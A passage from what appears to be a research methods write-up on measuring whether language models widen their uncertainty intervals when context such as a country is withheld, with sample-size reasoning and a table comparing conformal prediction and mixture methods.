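A response of 0 means that the width stays the same when context is missing, and 1 means that it grows by the right amount. If a model's standard deviation rises from 3 to 5 points when the country is left out, and the true between-context variance is 82, the response is (25 − 9)/82, or about 0.2.

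Any recalibration should use questions that aren't in the test, preferably about different health measures, with the levels of context in the same proportions as in the test. A method may use a different correction for each level only if it can identify the level without being given it. Half the prompts could mention that some facts are missing. If the model's Gaussians widen only in that half, the model can adjust when told that facts are missing but doesn't detect this on its own.

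The researcher should record requests for clarification instead of discarding them as invalid. One run could require an answer, and another could let the model ask for the missing fact and receive it. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks in a controlled way, provides useful categories of failure: a model may ask too little or too much, ask about the wrong thing, or fail to use the answer it receives.

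About 200 questions per level would give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points at 95% coverage and about 3 points at 80%. Calculations for the three-country rainfall example show that standard errors this small are enough to tell the main repairs apart. The calculations assume that the model knows each country's correlation to within a standard deviation of 0.1, and they ignore the cut-off at 1. The standard errors would be larger if many questions came from the same few countries.

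| Method | Interval length, country named | Coverage, country named | Interval length, country withheld | Coverage, country withheld | Coverage for the third country when withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 0.1 for every question | 0.39 | 95% | 0.39 | 21% | under 1% |
| Conformal prediction, one factor for all questions | 1.11 | 100% | 1.11 | 90% | 71% |
| Conformal prediction, separate factor for each level | 0.39 | 95% | 1.21 | 95% | 85% |
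| Mixture over all three countries | 0.39 | 95% | 1.09 | 95% | 92.5% |
| Mixture that omits the third country | 0.39 | 95% | 0.44 | 63% | under 1% |

The second, third and fourth methods all have 95% overall coverage when there are equal numbers of both kinds of question, so a benchmark that reported only the average would not show how they differ.
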